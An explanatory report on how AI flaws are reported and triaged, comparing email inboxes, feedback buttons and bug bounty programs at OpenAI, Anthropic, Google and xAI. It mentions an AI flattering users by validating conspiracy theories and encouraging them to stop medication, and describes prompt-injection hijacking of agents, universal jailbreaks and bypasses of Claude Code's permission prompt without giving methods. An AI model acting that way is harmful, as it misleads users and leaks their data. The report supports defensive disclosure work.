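# Reporting Channels for AI Flaws: Anonymity, Communication with Reporters, and Triage

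## AI flaws and the channels that take reports of them

A reporting channel for AI flaws lets people outside an AI company tell the company, or another body able to act, that an AI system does something it should not. Security researchers, academics and ordinary users all use these channels. A channel may be an email address, a web form, a paid program on a commercial platform, or an independent office that passes a report on to every company it concerns. Most of the practice comes from software security, where researchers and vendors spent about thirty years working out how outsiders can report a weakness without facing legal trouble or tipping off attackers. AI companies have adopted much of this practice, but it only partly fits their products.

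### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

*Flaw*, the broadest term, covers any condition or behavior of an AI system that allows violations of its stated or implied safety, security or other policies, even if no one has been harmed. For example, an image generator advertised as free of demographic bias has a flaw if it draws nearly every surgeon as a man.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. For example, an email assistant that obeys instructions in any incoming message has a vulnerability, because a stranger could email it instructions to forward the user's private mail. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to harm with or without an attacker, such as a chatbot inventing court cases when asked legal questions. An *incident* is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024)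 cites two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers with case law that a language model had made up. These incidents harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, although no attacker was involved.

The terms overlap, and usage varies by profession. Safety engineers tend to say "hazard" where security professionals say "vulnerability", according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys existing channels and presents a shared reporting form. Its definition of a flaw closely follows *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), a slide deck from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that describes a vulnerability as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of a security policy. *FLARE-AI* widens "security policy" to include safety and other undesirable effects.

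*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had used a different test, under which a flaw is unexpected model behavior outside the intent and scope that the developer has defined. A developer who promises little is therefore accountable for few flaws. The paper gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released a base model with a description so sparse that it rules out many reports. If implied policies also count, a reporter can object to behavior the developer never mentioned, but there will be more argument over what the developer implied.

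### The life of a report

Suppose a researcher discovers the weakness in the email assistant. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the Software Engineering Institute's team for handling software vulnerabilities, divides the process into phases. Its *CVD in a Nutshell* lists discovery, then reporting, then validation and prioritization, then a remedy. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* extends the list to public awareness.

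The researcher has to find out where to report the flaw. A vendor may publish a policy page, list a program on a commercial platform, or post a security.txt file, which is a standard text file with contact details, on its website. Developers often keep two or three addresses for different kinds of problem, and the distinctions can be subtle, according to Longpre and colleagues. When they looked, Google sorted attacks on prompts into four categories, accepted three of them in its vulnerability program, and sent complaints about content elsewhere.

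The researcher then submits a description of what happened and in which product, with evidence. The vendor acknowledges the report, so the researcher at least knows it arrived. An analyst tries to reproduce the behavior and checks whether somebody else has already reported it. If the problem is real and new, the analyst rates its severity, in software often using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and passes it to the engineers who can act on it. Security teams call this sorting *triage*. When a report goes to several companies, each may need to repeat the check, so the phases can recur within one case, as CERT/CC points out.

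The engineers prepare a fix, ideally a patch, and publication comes last. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the researcher tells the affected parties first and withholds the details for an agreed period, the *embargo*. Cattell and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately, and waited the customary 90 days before publishing. A software vulnerability often gets a numbered entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog dating from 1999, where any organization that runs the product can look it up. If the vendor rejects the report, the researcher can still publish and argue the case publicly. Bugcrowd and HackerOne, the two largest companies in paid reporting, also offer appeals or mediation.

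### Who receives reports

A *disclosure program* is a published policy and channel for receiving reports, with no payment to reporters. It sets out what researchers may test and how to submit reports, and often includes some promise not to sue those who follow the rules. A *bug bounty* is a disclosure program that pays for valid reports. Some vendors run their own bounties, and others hire a platform, which may also do part of the triage.

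A *coordinator* is a third party, independent of any vendor, that takes a report, works out who else has the same problem, tells them all, and manages the publication date. CERT/CC has done this for software since 1988, according to the *CERT Guide to CVD*, and its parent institute now also has an AI security team.

Incident databases record events after they happen so that developers, researchers and regulators can learn from them. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine such databases, with entry counts updated to June 2025. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, had more than 4,500 entries, the nonprofit AI Incident Database had more than 1,000, and the AI Vulnerability Database had 53. Most of the databases drew on press coverage or research papers. Someone who finds a new, unfixed flaw gains little by reporting it only to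 such a database. Cattell and colleagues noted in 2024 that these databases had no procedure for coordinated disclosure and no way for a vendor to reply.

### Why practices built for software fit AI poorly

A conventional bug is usually either present or absent, but a language model gives varying answers to the same prompt, and its developer expects some of them to be wrong. Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter to show how this affects reporting. A user who reports one missed spam message tells the vendor almost nothing, and even thousands of missed messages may require only routine retraining, but a repeatable way to get past the filter is worth reporting. At the other extreme, some outputs are so unacceptable to the developer that a single one counts as a flaw. Someone has to decide where each report falls on this range.

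McGregor and colleagues encountered this difficulty in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and earned a total of $7,400. Reviewers sent most submissions back at the first stage, most often because the reporter had shown a single instance of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic pattern. Showing a pattern requires many samples and an argument about how the reporter chose them. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review.

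AI flaws are also harder to reproduce, because most consumer models run on the developer's servers, where users cannot see which version is answering them. An outsider who fails to repeat a reported behavior therefore cannot tell whether the report was mistaken or the model has since been updated without notice. A fix can also stop working in the next version, so Cattell and colleagues want vendors to keep the samples from accepted reports and rerun them periodically. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to act on a report they need to know the model's version, the mode and how the user reached it. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, is available on the company's own website, through its programming interface and inside other companies' products. At DEF CON, the reviewers discovered halfway through that the organizers had connected OLMo's safety filter in a more permissive way than expected.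 Participants could not see this, and it accounted directly or indirectly for many of the reports.

Engineers can often correct a software bug by changing a few lines, but fixing a model means retraining it, altering its design, or redefining what it is for. Redefining its purpose can be the quickest option. One DEF CON participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, while its documentation implied support for that use. The reviewers responded by amending the model card, the public description of a model's uses and limits, to disclaim legal advice. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) report in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that OpenAI has given the lack of a direct fix as a reason for keeping model safety problems out of its bug bounty. There is also much less reason for an embargo when no patch is coming, because its purpose is to give the vendor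 time to prepare one. Bieringer and colleagues consider how to disclose flaws responsibly under these conditions an open question. They suggest that organizations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which would at least give providers time to tighten access and add other defenses.

The last difficulty is that a single flaw can involve many companies. Many attacks on AI work against whole classes of model, and many products run on a model that another company built. The seller of such a product may be unable to fix the flaw, and the researcher may not know whose model the product uses. Companies that receive a report do not by default pass it to others, so the researcher has to write to each of them. The severity of the flaw also varies between products. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of a vision system that confuses red with green, which is dangerous in a self-driving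 car but a nuisance in a supermarket checkout that sorts apples.

Researchers disagree about whether existing reporting methods can be adapted to AI flaws. Bieringer and colleagues call the attempt "doomed to fail". Piao and colleagues describe a contrary view, that the outcome of a failure matters more than its mechanism. On this view, if an attacker obtains private data, the vendor has a vulnerability, whether the attacker used a database command or a prompt. This seems right for cases like the email assistant, and the established process can handle most of the work there. The process is much less useful for the biased image generator, where there is no intruder and the dispute is over what the product should do.

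### From the 2024 proposal to the 2025 call

The Software Engineering Institute's 2021 slides had already raised the question of giving CVE numbers to flaws in machine learning. AI Village, the group that organizes AI hacking at DEF CON, has a page called *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* about the origins of the fuller proposal. In it, Sven Cattell writes that discussions at the first Generative Red Team, a public exercise in attacking language models, led him to write down a process. He says he and Avijit Ghosh then turned it into the 2024 paper.

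*Coordinated flaw disclosure* starts from an extended model card, in which the developer states the system's intent and scope. The intent includes measurable targets where possible. For example, a malware detector's card might promise a false positive rate of 0.001 for every customer above a certain size. The scope lists known problems that the developer will not or cannot resolve within the next year. A reporter submits a set of inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the claimed flaw falls within scope and violates the intent. It may also reject the report on statistical grounds, for example because the reporter picked an unrepresentative sample.

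Reporters whose reports are rejected can appeal to an independent panel. Cattell and colleagues consider the panel the main component, because the vendor is often the only party able to verify a flaw and should not also be the only judge of it. The panel could examine confidential data that the vendor would not show the reporter. For general-purpose models, they add a common-use clause, which makes flaws in a model's performance of a task reportable once enough people use it for that task, even if the developer never listed the task.

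Cattell wrote that the process was untested. The DEF CON event tried it and confirmed the need for clear documentation, because nobody can show a violation of an intent that was never stated. The event was a weaker test of the appeal. People responsible for OLMo's own safety program judged the reports, although volunteers took the participants' side in discussions. The developer had also agreed to the exercise in advance, so the event did not test whether a panel could overrule an unwilling vendor.

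Also in 2024, researchers, security specialists and policy experts met at a workshop on third-party evaluation of AI. The workshop led to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper with 34 authors that called for legal protection of good-faith researchers, a standard flaw report and a central body to route reports among developers. One of its authors argued in a post about the paper for Bugcrowd that email addresses are not enough and that researchers need a secure platform with anonymous submission, ongoing communication and efficient triage. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, also backed a central hub and bounties for flaws. Bugcrowd and HackerOne both sell reporting platforms, so they had a commercial interest in the remedy, though the paper's academic authors had no such interest.

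### Two surveys of existing channels

Two research teams have since studied what people encounter when they report flaws. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 prominent reporting systems. Four belonged to AI developers (one each at Anthropic and Google, two at OpenAI), and the rest to security coordinators, incident databases and similar bodies. The team recorded what each system accepted, what information it collected and what happened to a report afterwards. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations, including 14 academics and nine employees of AI developers. The experts tried prototypes of a new reporting form or answered questions about it, and some security researchers used the prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier.

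The 12 systems differed widely. Eight shared or coordinated reports with other organizations, nine offered some path to public disclosure, and only three allowed anonymity. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know about the OpenAI and Anthropic channels, and even fewer had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on reports involving child sexual abuse material, where a reporter may break the law by keeping the evidence. The team chose prominent systems and consulted mainly North American and European organizations, so the survey describes the better-known systems. The team also used the survey to justify a tool it was building, which is a possible source of bias, although others can easily check the contents of a public form.

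Piao and colleagues took 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each vendor's disclosure policy in security.txt files, on bounty platforms, through search engines and on the company's own site. They found no channel for 96 vendors (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty and 16% an unpaid disclosure program, while 21 vendors offered only a contact address or similar channel with a few lines of text. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that build foundation models were much more likely than the rest to have a channel. Only 8% of them had none, compared with 68% of data science platform vendors.

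The team also recorded how often policies declared particular AI problems in or out of scope. In the selection below, model extraction means using a model's answers to copy it, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block.

| Problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization failures | 8 | 0 |
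| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but they suggest fairly clearly that vendors welcome reports of broken security boundaries or stolen models, while many turn away reports about what a model says. Public incidents, however, tend to involve model output. Of the 320 incidents in the sample that involved vendors, 26% concerned discrimination and toxicity and 15% concerned misinformation. This comparison needs some caution because the AI Incident Database relies heavily on press coverage, and quietly repaired security holes rarely make the news. A policy that does not mention AI vulnerabilities also does not mean that the vendor refuses reports of them. The coding company Cursor had patched some even though its policy did not mention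 them.

These figures describe mid-2025, and policies change quickly. Piao and colleagues found that seven companies revised the AI provisions of their policies in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in 2025 by August, when their data end. Longpre and colleagues last checked the developers' forms between July 2025 and January 2026. Since then, CPO Magazine has reported on US government guidance for setting up a disclosure program, written as organizations prepare for attackers who use AI to find vulnerabilities quickly. In July 2026, Carnegie Mellon University announced in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that FLARE-AI, the shared form that Longpre and colleagues had presented as a demonstration, now connects to CERT/CC's case management system, where staff can review a report and coordinate disclosure among all the vendors it affects.

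## Email inboxes and feedback buttons

An email address is about the cheapest reporting channel a company can open. The company publishes the address and has somebody read the messages, and anyone with an email account can write to it. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2* favors a dedicated address or a web contact form for getting reports to the people who can fix the problem. More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no reporting channel, so even a basic inbox would be an improvement for them.

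Reporting through a platform can take more effort than sending an email. CERT/CC now handles its cases through a web platform called VINCE. According to CERT/CC, someone without a VINCE account can submit a report but cannot talk to the vendors or receive updates. A person who only ever finds one flaw may not bother to open an account. Email also lets the reporter describe an unusual problem at any length and attach transcripts and screenshots.

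Some AI developers take safety reports by email. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes problems with model responses from the company's security program and invites people to email jailbreaks and other safety issues to usersafety@anthropic.com, with enough detail for staff to replicate them. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, lists safety@x.ai in its security.txt file as the address for reporting jailbreaks and similar problems.

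### Google's case for the feedback button

A feedback button takes even less effort, because the user is already looking at the response that went wrong. In Gemini, Google's chatbot, the user clicks "Bad response" and can then pick a reason such as "Offensive / Unsafe", write a comment and include uploaded files. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, Google automatically receives the conversation with the feedback. When someone reports a response in Google's office applications, the company also collects the documents and emails Gemini was working from.

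Google wants both researchers and ordinary users to report content problems through the product. When the company launched a dedicated AI bounty program in October 2025, vice presidents Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) wrote in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that in-product feedback captures details such as user context and model version. Safety teams need these details to diagnose a model's behavior and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". Google also argued that a reward program is meant to bring in security and abuse reports quickly and is the wrong format for content issues, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

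Google's staff had learned the value of those details from an earlier bounty. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) reviews more than 140 reports on the company's generative AI products, about one in six of which led a product team to make a change. Sometimes the staff could not reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video, for example because the model's tuning had changed. A behavior may also appear only about once in a hundred attempts. If each attempt is independent, an analyst who tries the prompt 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it.

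Brown and Jaycox also found it hard to tell one jailbreak from another, which matters in a program that pays only the first reporter. Feedback buttons avoid disputes over whether a jailbreak has already been reported, because users aren't paid for their reports.

These are good reasons to collect metadata automatically, but they are irrelevant to whether the reporter should get a reply. A feedback system could record the model version and also issue a case number.

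The emphasis on long-term training is easier to dispute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research program, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. Their point is plausible because many safeguards are separate from the model. xAI (2025) describes filters in its frontier AI framework that check conversations for narrow topics in biology and chemistry and return a refusal. A developer can adjust such a filter without retraining the model.

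A developer can also withdraw an update quickly. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to ChatGPT about a week after releasing it, when users complained that the model was validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. Google may be right that removing a tendency from a model altogether takes a long time, but a report of a dangerous jailbreak may call for a new filter within a week. A pool of feedback awaiting the next round of training is a poor place for such a report.

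Automatic attachment also reduces the reporter's privacy. Gemini users must sign in to give feedback, human reviewers may read it, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, though disconnected from the user's account. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) adds that when users who have turned off activity saving send feedback, the company also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. A report about one bad answer may therefore include an unrelated conversation about, for example, the user's health.

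### What email lacks

Email doesn't require a report to include the model, version or date, so reporters have to know what to include, and vendors' guidance is uneven. For ordinary security bugs, xAI's security.txt file requests an attack scenario, steps to reproduce the problem, its impact and a severity score. For model safety problems, the file gives only an email address.

CERT/CC considers email convenient but not very good for tracking several cases at once. A sent message has no case number, so the sender cannot look up whether anyone has opened it. Two people who report the same jailbreak in different words start two unconnected threads. Everyone with access to a shared mailbox can read everything in it, and copies of each message remain with the sender's mail provider and on any device that has downloaded it.

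PGP encryption is the traditional way to protect the contents of an email. The vendor publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps the matching decryption key private. Both sides need the right software, and the vendor has to keep its published key up to date. The key that CERT/CC created in February 2024, for example, was due to expire that October. CERT/CC left PGP out of VINCE because it found encrypted email error-prone, especially at scale. CERT/CC's *Create Secure Channels for Reporting* advises new programs to rely on encrypted web connections and strong authentication instead. xAI's security.txt file lists no encryption key.

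A company can keep its email address and add tools behind it. The table shows how far they help.

| What plain email lacks | What can help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | An auto-reply can ask for the model version and a transcript | The reporter can ignore the request |
| Case number and status | A ticketing system can turn each email into a numbered case | Staff must update the case and let the reporter see its status |
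| Duplicate detection | A ticketing system lets staff search and merge cases | Someone must judge whether two different prompts exploit the same weakness |
| Access control | A ticketing system can restrict a case to the staff working on it | Copies of the original email stay outside those restrictions |
| Encryption by default | PGP protects the text of a message | Each sender has to set it up and remember to use it |
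| Protection of sender data | Staff can remove the sender's name before passing a report on | The address and time of sending stay visible, even with PGP |

A web form solves many of the remaining problems. It can reject incomplete reports and encrypt every submission in transit without effort from the reporter, and it doesn't have to ask for a name. CERT/CC considers forms preferable for many organizations because most vulnerability reports have a similar structure. But a form helps only if it asks the right questions, and Longpre and colleagues found that most of the AI reporting systems they surveyed asked only for the model's name or left further details to free text.

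### The report to safety@x.ai

A reporting tool cannot make a company act on the reports it receives. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed safety@x.ai about a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. He attached screenshots of several responses, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he received only an automated reply. He had used the intended channel, since xAI's bounty program excludes model issues and directs them to that address. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI invites safety reports and promises to take every one seriously.

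This account of a single report comes from the person who sent it, in an essay arguing for new reporting rules, so it does not establish how xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, treats reports in general. Staff may have read the email and fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper knew from the auto-reply that his message had arrived, but he had no way to learn whether anyone had opened it, judged it a duplicate or passed it to an engineer. A case number with a visible status would have let him check some of this.

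Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be another reason for such silence. They cite a 2024 warning by legal scholars that a developer's records of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. The essay offers no evidence that this explains xAI's conduct. But if companies do have this fear, it also discourages them from adding a ticketing system, the most useful improvement to an inbox, because it would record when they learned of a problem and what they did next.

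xAI has its own argument for expecting less from outside reports. In its framework, xAI contrasts AI models with social media, where many people see an abusive post and can report it. Most AI use is private, which in the company's view makes third-party reporting less useful. xAI instead monitors how people use Grok in public on X, the social media platform, and responds to the risks it sees there. The argument has some force for misuse, since a person who gets dangerous help from a model in private is unlikely to report it. It is much weaker for researchers, who look for these failures on purpose and want to report them. Monitoring public posts would also miss a jailbreak that a researcher has responsibly kept off social media.

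Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's in-product options. The thumbs-down button let them label a response as unsafe or as a harmful action, but they got no acknowledgment and no way to track the report. The other option was a legal complaint, for which Google asks users to explain why the content is unlawful in their country and warns that submitting the form does not guarantee any action. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that neither route suits a detailed report of a universal jailbreak, partly because there is no way to describe the method rather than individual responses. That last point seems overstated, since Google tells users they can add written comments to their feedback, although users with school accounts and some with work accounts cannot. The lack of a reply or a case number is the more serious problem for a researcher with an urgent finding.

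### Patterns in many weak reports

Feedback buttons are better suited to problems that no single report could prove. For example, a developer can learn far more from a sudden rise in complaints that a chatbot has become too agreeable than from any one complaint. Dai and colleagues call the organized version of this *aggregated individual reporting*. People affected by a particular AI system report their bad experiences, and an administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves. The administrator also decides in advance what kind of pattern will lead to action.

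Dai and colleagues' main model is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which two US health agencies run. The agencies look for side effects that turn up more often than the background rate, and then investigate. They do not need to establish that a vaccine caused the illness in any one report. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that investigators could have confirmed this sooner by breaking the reports down by demographic group from the start.

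In the ChatGPT episode, social media combined the complaints by accident. Likes and reposts on X pushed similar complaints to the top of people's feeds, which made it obvious that the problem was widespread. At around the same time, Reddit users were describing severe mental health crises that appeared to involve ChatGPT, some of which had lasted for weeks. OpenAI made no comparable public response to those accounts. Dai and colleagues suspect this was partly because Reddit presented them as separate personal stories, although they acknowledge that the underlying problem was also harder to fix. Social media favors failures that are funny or shocking and affect nearly everyone. A failure that affects only speakers of one language, for example, could go unnoticed for a long time.

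Organizations that collect complaints also need to look for patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the relevant banks, which must respond to each one. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from patterns in that database, though academics have found troubling ones. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, had more success with a browser extension that let people flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. The combined data showed that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for such videos and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm in response to the findings.

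Report counts are also hard to compare across groups, because some people report more readily than others. Suppose a chatbot fails 100 speakers of each of two languages. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second report the failure, the developer receives ten reports from one group and two from the other. An administrator can assume a limit on how much reporting rates vary and look for differences too large for that variation to explain. It can also verify a sample of reports or gather other evidence about who is reporting. Sudden changes over time are easier to interpret than differences between groups, provided that people's willingness to report has stayed roughly the same.

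Much depends on who runs the system. A developer knows when it changed the model and can correct a problem directly, but it can also define the scope narrowly or ignore the results. An outside body, such as a nonprofit or a government agency, has little information beyond the reports and cannot change the model, though it can bring legal or media pressure. Dai and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which a hospital system collects its clinicians' reports on an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. The hospital does not control the software, but as a customer it can press the developer for corrections and, in the meantime, warn staff about the kinds of errors reported.

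## Adapting bug bounty platforms to AI flaws

Unlike an email inbox, a commercial bug bounty platform gives each report its own case, lets the reporter follow its status, and lets staff restrict who sees it. Software companies have used these platforms for more than a decade, so one way to address the shortage of AI reporting channels is to use them for AI flaws too.

### The platforms' case for themselves

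In its post on the March 2025 call for outside evaluation, Bugcrowd says that platforms like its own "prove the power of incentivizing vulnerability discovery through bug bounties." It wants AI developers to start similar programs that also cover safety, trustworthiness and ethics. It adds that existing platforms can supply much of the reporting interface because they already have experience managing vulnerabilities.

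Cohen and Sherrets, who work on HackerOne's policy and AI programs, write that outside researchers regularly find software bugs that a vendor's own staff missed, and that "a similar model can be applied to AI systems". They also want AI developers to disclose by default the flaws that outsiders find. Cohen (2026) made a related case to the UK government in HackerOne's February 2026 submission, *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information*, which called formal disclosure programs, paid testing and protection for good-faith researchers essential to the security of AI infrastructure.

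Both companies have a commercial interest in this advice, and much of their evidence comes from their own business. Cohen and Sherrets point to HackerOne's work for Anthropic and Snapchat, and HackerOne's website carries Anthropic's announcement of a larger jailbreak bounty, *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Neither company reports in its post how many AI flaws its programs have found or how many the developers fixed. But the platforms have long experience of sorting reports from strangers, so their argument is worth testing on the AI programs they now host.

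### How a platform handles a report

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, run a command on a user's computer without asking permission. Anthropic takes such reports through its bug bounty program on HackerOne and updated the program's rules in May 2026.

Researchers start by filling out a form. Anthropic wants one vulnerability per report, unless the researcher needs to combine several to show the effect, and requires steps to reproduce the problem and a working demonstration. To help Anthropic's staff investigate and confirm the report, researchers must test from accounts they registered with a HackerOne email alias and add their HackerOne username to each request they send.

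Submitting the form opens a case thread where the researcher and the people handling the report exchange messages and files. OpenAI has told researchers to keep all communication about a vulnerability inside its Bugcrowd program.

If the company pays for it, a platform analyst checks the report first, including whether it falls within the program's scope. On Bugcrowd, most reports to OpenAI get an initial priority from the platform's standard catalog of bug types. The report then goes to the company's security team, which may disagree with the analyst. On its 2024 Bugcrowd page, OpenAI reserved the right to change priorities but promised a detailed explanation whenever it lowered one. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and to do its best to keep researchers informed.

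Staff typically change a valid report's status to triaged and later to resolved, or close a report as a duplicate, as informational or as not applicable. Anthropic may use "Not Applicable" for false or purely theoretical reports that researchers took from an automated scanner or an AI model without checking them.

The company then decides on a reward and the platform usually pays it, which normally means collecting the researcher's legal and tax details. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a vulnerability that it can fully reproduce. Several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn a single bounty.

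Researchers need the company's agreement to publish their reports. OpenAI's 2024 page set a target of authorizing release within 90 days of receiving a report. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. Under a November 2025 policy, OpenAI (2025) also issues CVE numbers for security vulnerabilities that outsiders report. The policy covers technical weaknesses that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data, a description that fits a stolen password much better than a biased answer.

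Even the Claude Code example is hard to fit into this process. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a general fix for ways around the permission prompt. It still welcomed reports, but warned that staff would probably close them as duplicates if the general fix was going to cover them. A researcher who reported a new and genuine weakness could therefore get the same answer as someone who repeated an old report. Anthropic also treats some risky behavior as the user's responsibility. For example, if a user lets Claude Code edit files automatically and other software then runs those files, Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability in Claude Code.

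### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI's bug bounty used to exclude nearly all model behavior. Its 2024 Bugcrowd page stated the exclusion under a warning in capital letters that ended "DO NOT SKIM OVER IT", which suggests that many people had been submitting jailbreaks anyway. Researchers had to report jailbreaks, harmful answers and hallucinations through a separate web form. OpenAI explained that safety issues were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The bounty covered such an issue only if it also had a security impact that staff could verify directly.

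On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty, also on Bugcrowd, for abuse and safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Much of the program covers agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user, such as OpenAI's Atlas browser. Researchers can report a web page or message that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. They can also report other harmful actions by an agent if they show the harm is plausible and material. The program also accepts reports of leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and of ways around its controls on bots and banned accounts.

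Some of these flaws involve other companies' software. Agents often connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. OpenAI requires anyone testing these connections to follow the outside service's terms. A researcher may therefore have OpenAI's permission to study a hijacked agent but lack permission from the company whose service the attack passes through.

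OpenAI's safety bug bounty offered a top reward of $7,500 at launch, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn that amount, a researcher had to report a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps or mitigations. It is reasonable to ask for a recommendation when the fix is something like making an agent ask before it sends an email, but recommending a fix is much harder when it involves training data or filters that outsiders cannot see.

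OpenAI's public program still excludes jailbreaks. The examples it gives are mild, such as the model using rude language or repeating information that anyone could find with a search engine. Jailbreaks that produced instructions for a biological weapon would be far more serious, but OpenAI handles these through private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. OpenAI (2026) made its biology campaign an ongoing program in July.

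OpenAI may reward flaws it has not listed, case by case, if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It used similar reasoning in 2024, when it rejected safety issues because they were not discrete and directly fixable. Researchers can now argue that a particular safety flaw meets the test, though a bias that appears across thousands of answers would probably still fail it.

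OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams triage submissions and may move a report from one program to the other, depending on its scope and which team owns the problem, so a researcher who picks the wrong program does not have to start again. Researchers need this flexibility because the boundary between the programs is unclear. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, evading a ban belongs in the safety program, while gaining access to data or features without permission belongs in the security program. But Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* listed unauthorized access among the findings that the safety program would reward. OpenAI does not describe a way to transfer jailbreak reports, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak has to look for another channel.

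OpenAI's safety bounty program has paid few rewards, according to public figures. Quinn found that Bugcrowd listed two rewarded safety reports within days of the launch, with an average payment of $500. Later in 2026, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, counted six and gave the recent average as $250, the program's minimum. By comparison, OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and the safety program's launch, or about 12 a month. The essay dates the safety program from July 2025, but OpenAI announced it publicly only in March 2026, so the gap is smaller than the essay suggests.

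The essay's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. It also considers that few researchers may know about the program and that OpenAI may read the rules narrowly to save money. The totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right because they leave out rejected reports and the reasons for rejecting them.

In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for security bugs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the middle of the reward range rose more than fourfold on average for findings of at least medium severity. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for critical vulnerabilities in ChatGPT and its other core products. Exceptional ones still earn up to $100,000, or up to $172,000 with the new bonuses for report quality, loyalty and special campaigns. Pogorelec mentions no change to the Safety Bug Bounty.

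If the maximum reward for safety reports is still $7,500, an ordinary critical bug can earn four times as much as the most serious safety flaw. Researchers who can find both have reason to concentrate on security. OpenAI could narrow the gap by extending the bonus for report quality to safety reports. The company says a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate a bug and develop a fix, and staff need the same help with an agent that misbehaves only sometimes.

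### Anthropic's and Google's programs

On May 7, 2026, Anthropic closed its unpaid HackerOne disclosure program to new reports and directed researchers to its bounty, while continuing to triage the reports it already had (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers no longer have to choose between two HackerOne programs for ordinary vulnerabilities. The bounty covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code but still excludes jailbreaks, along with harmful content and hallucinations.

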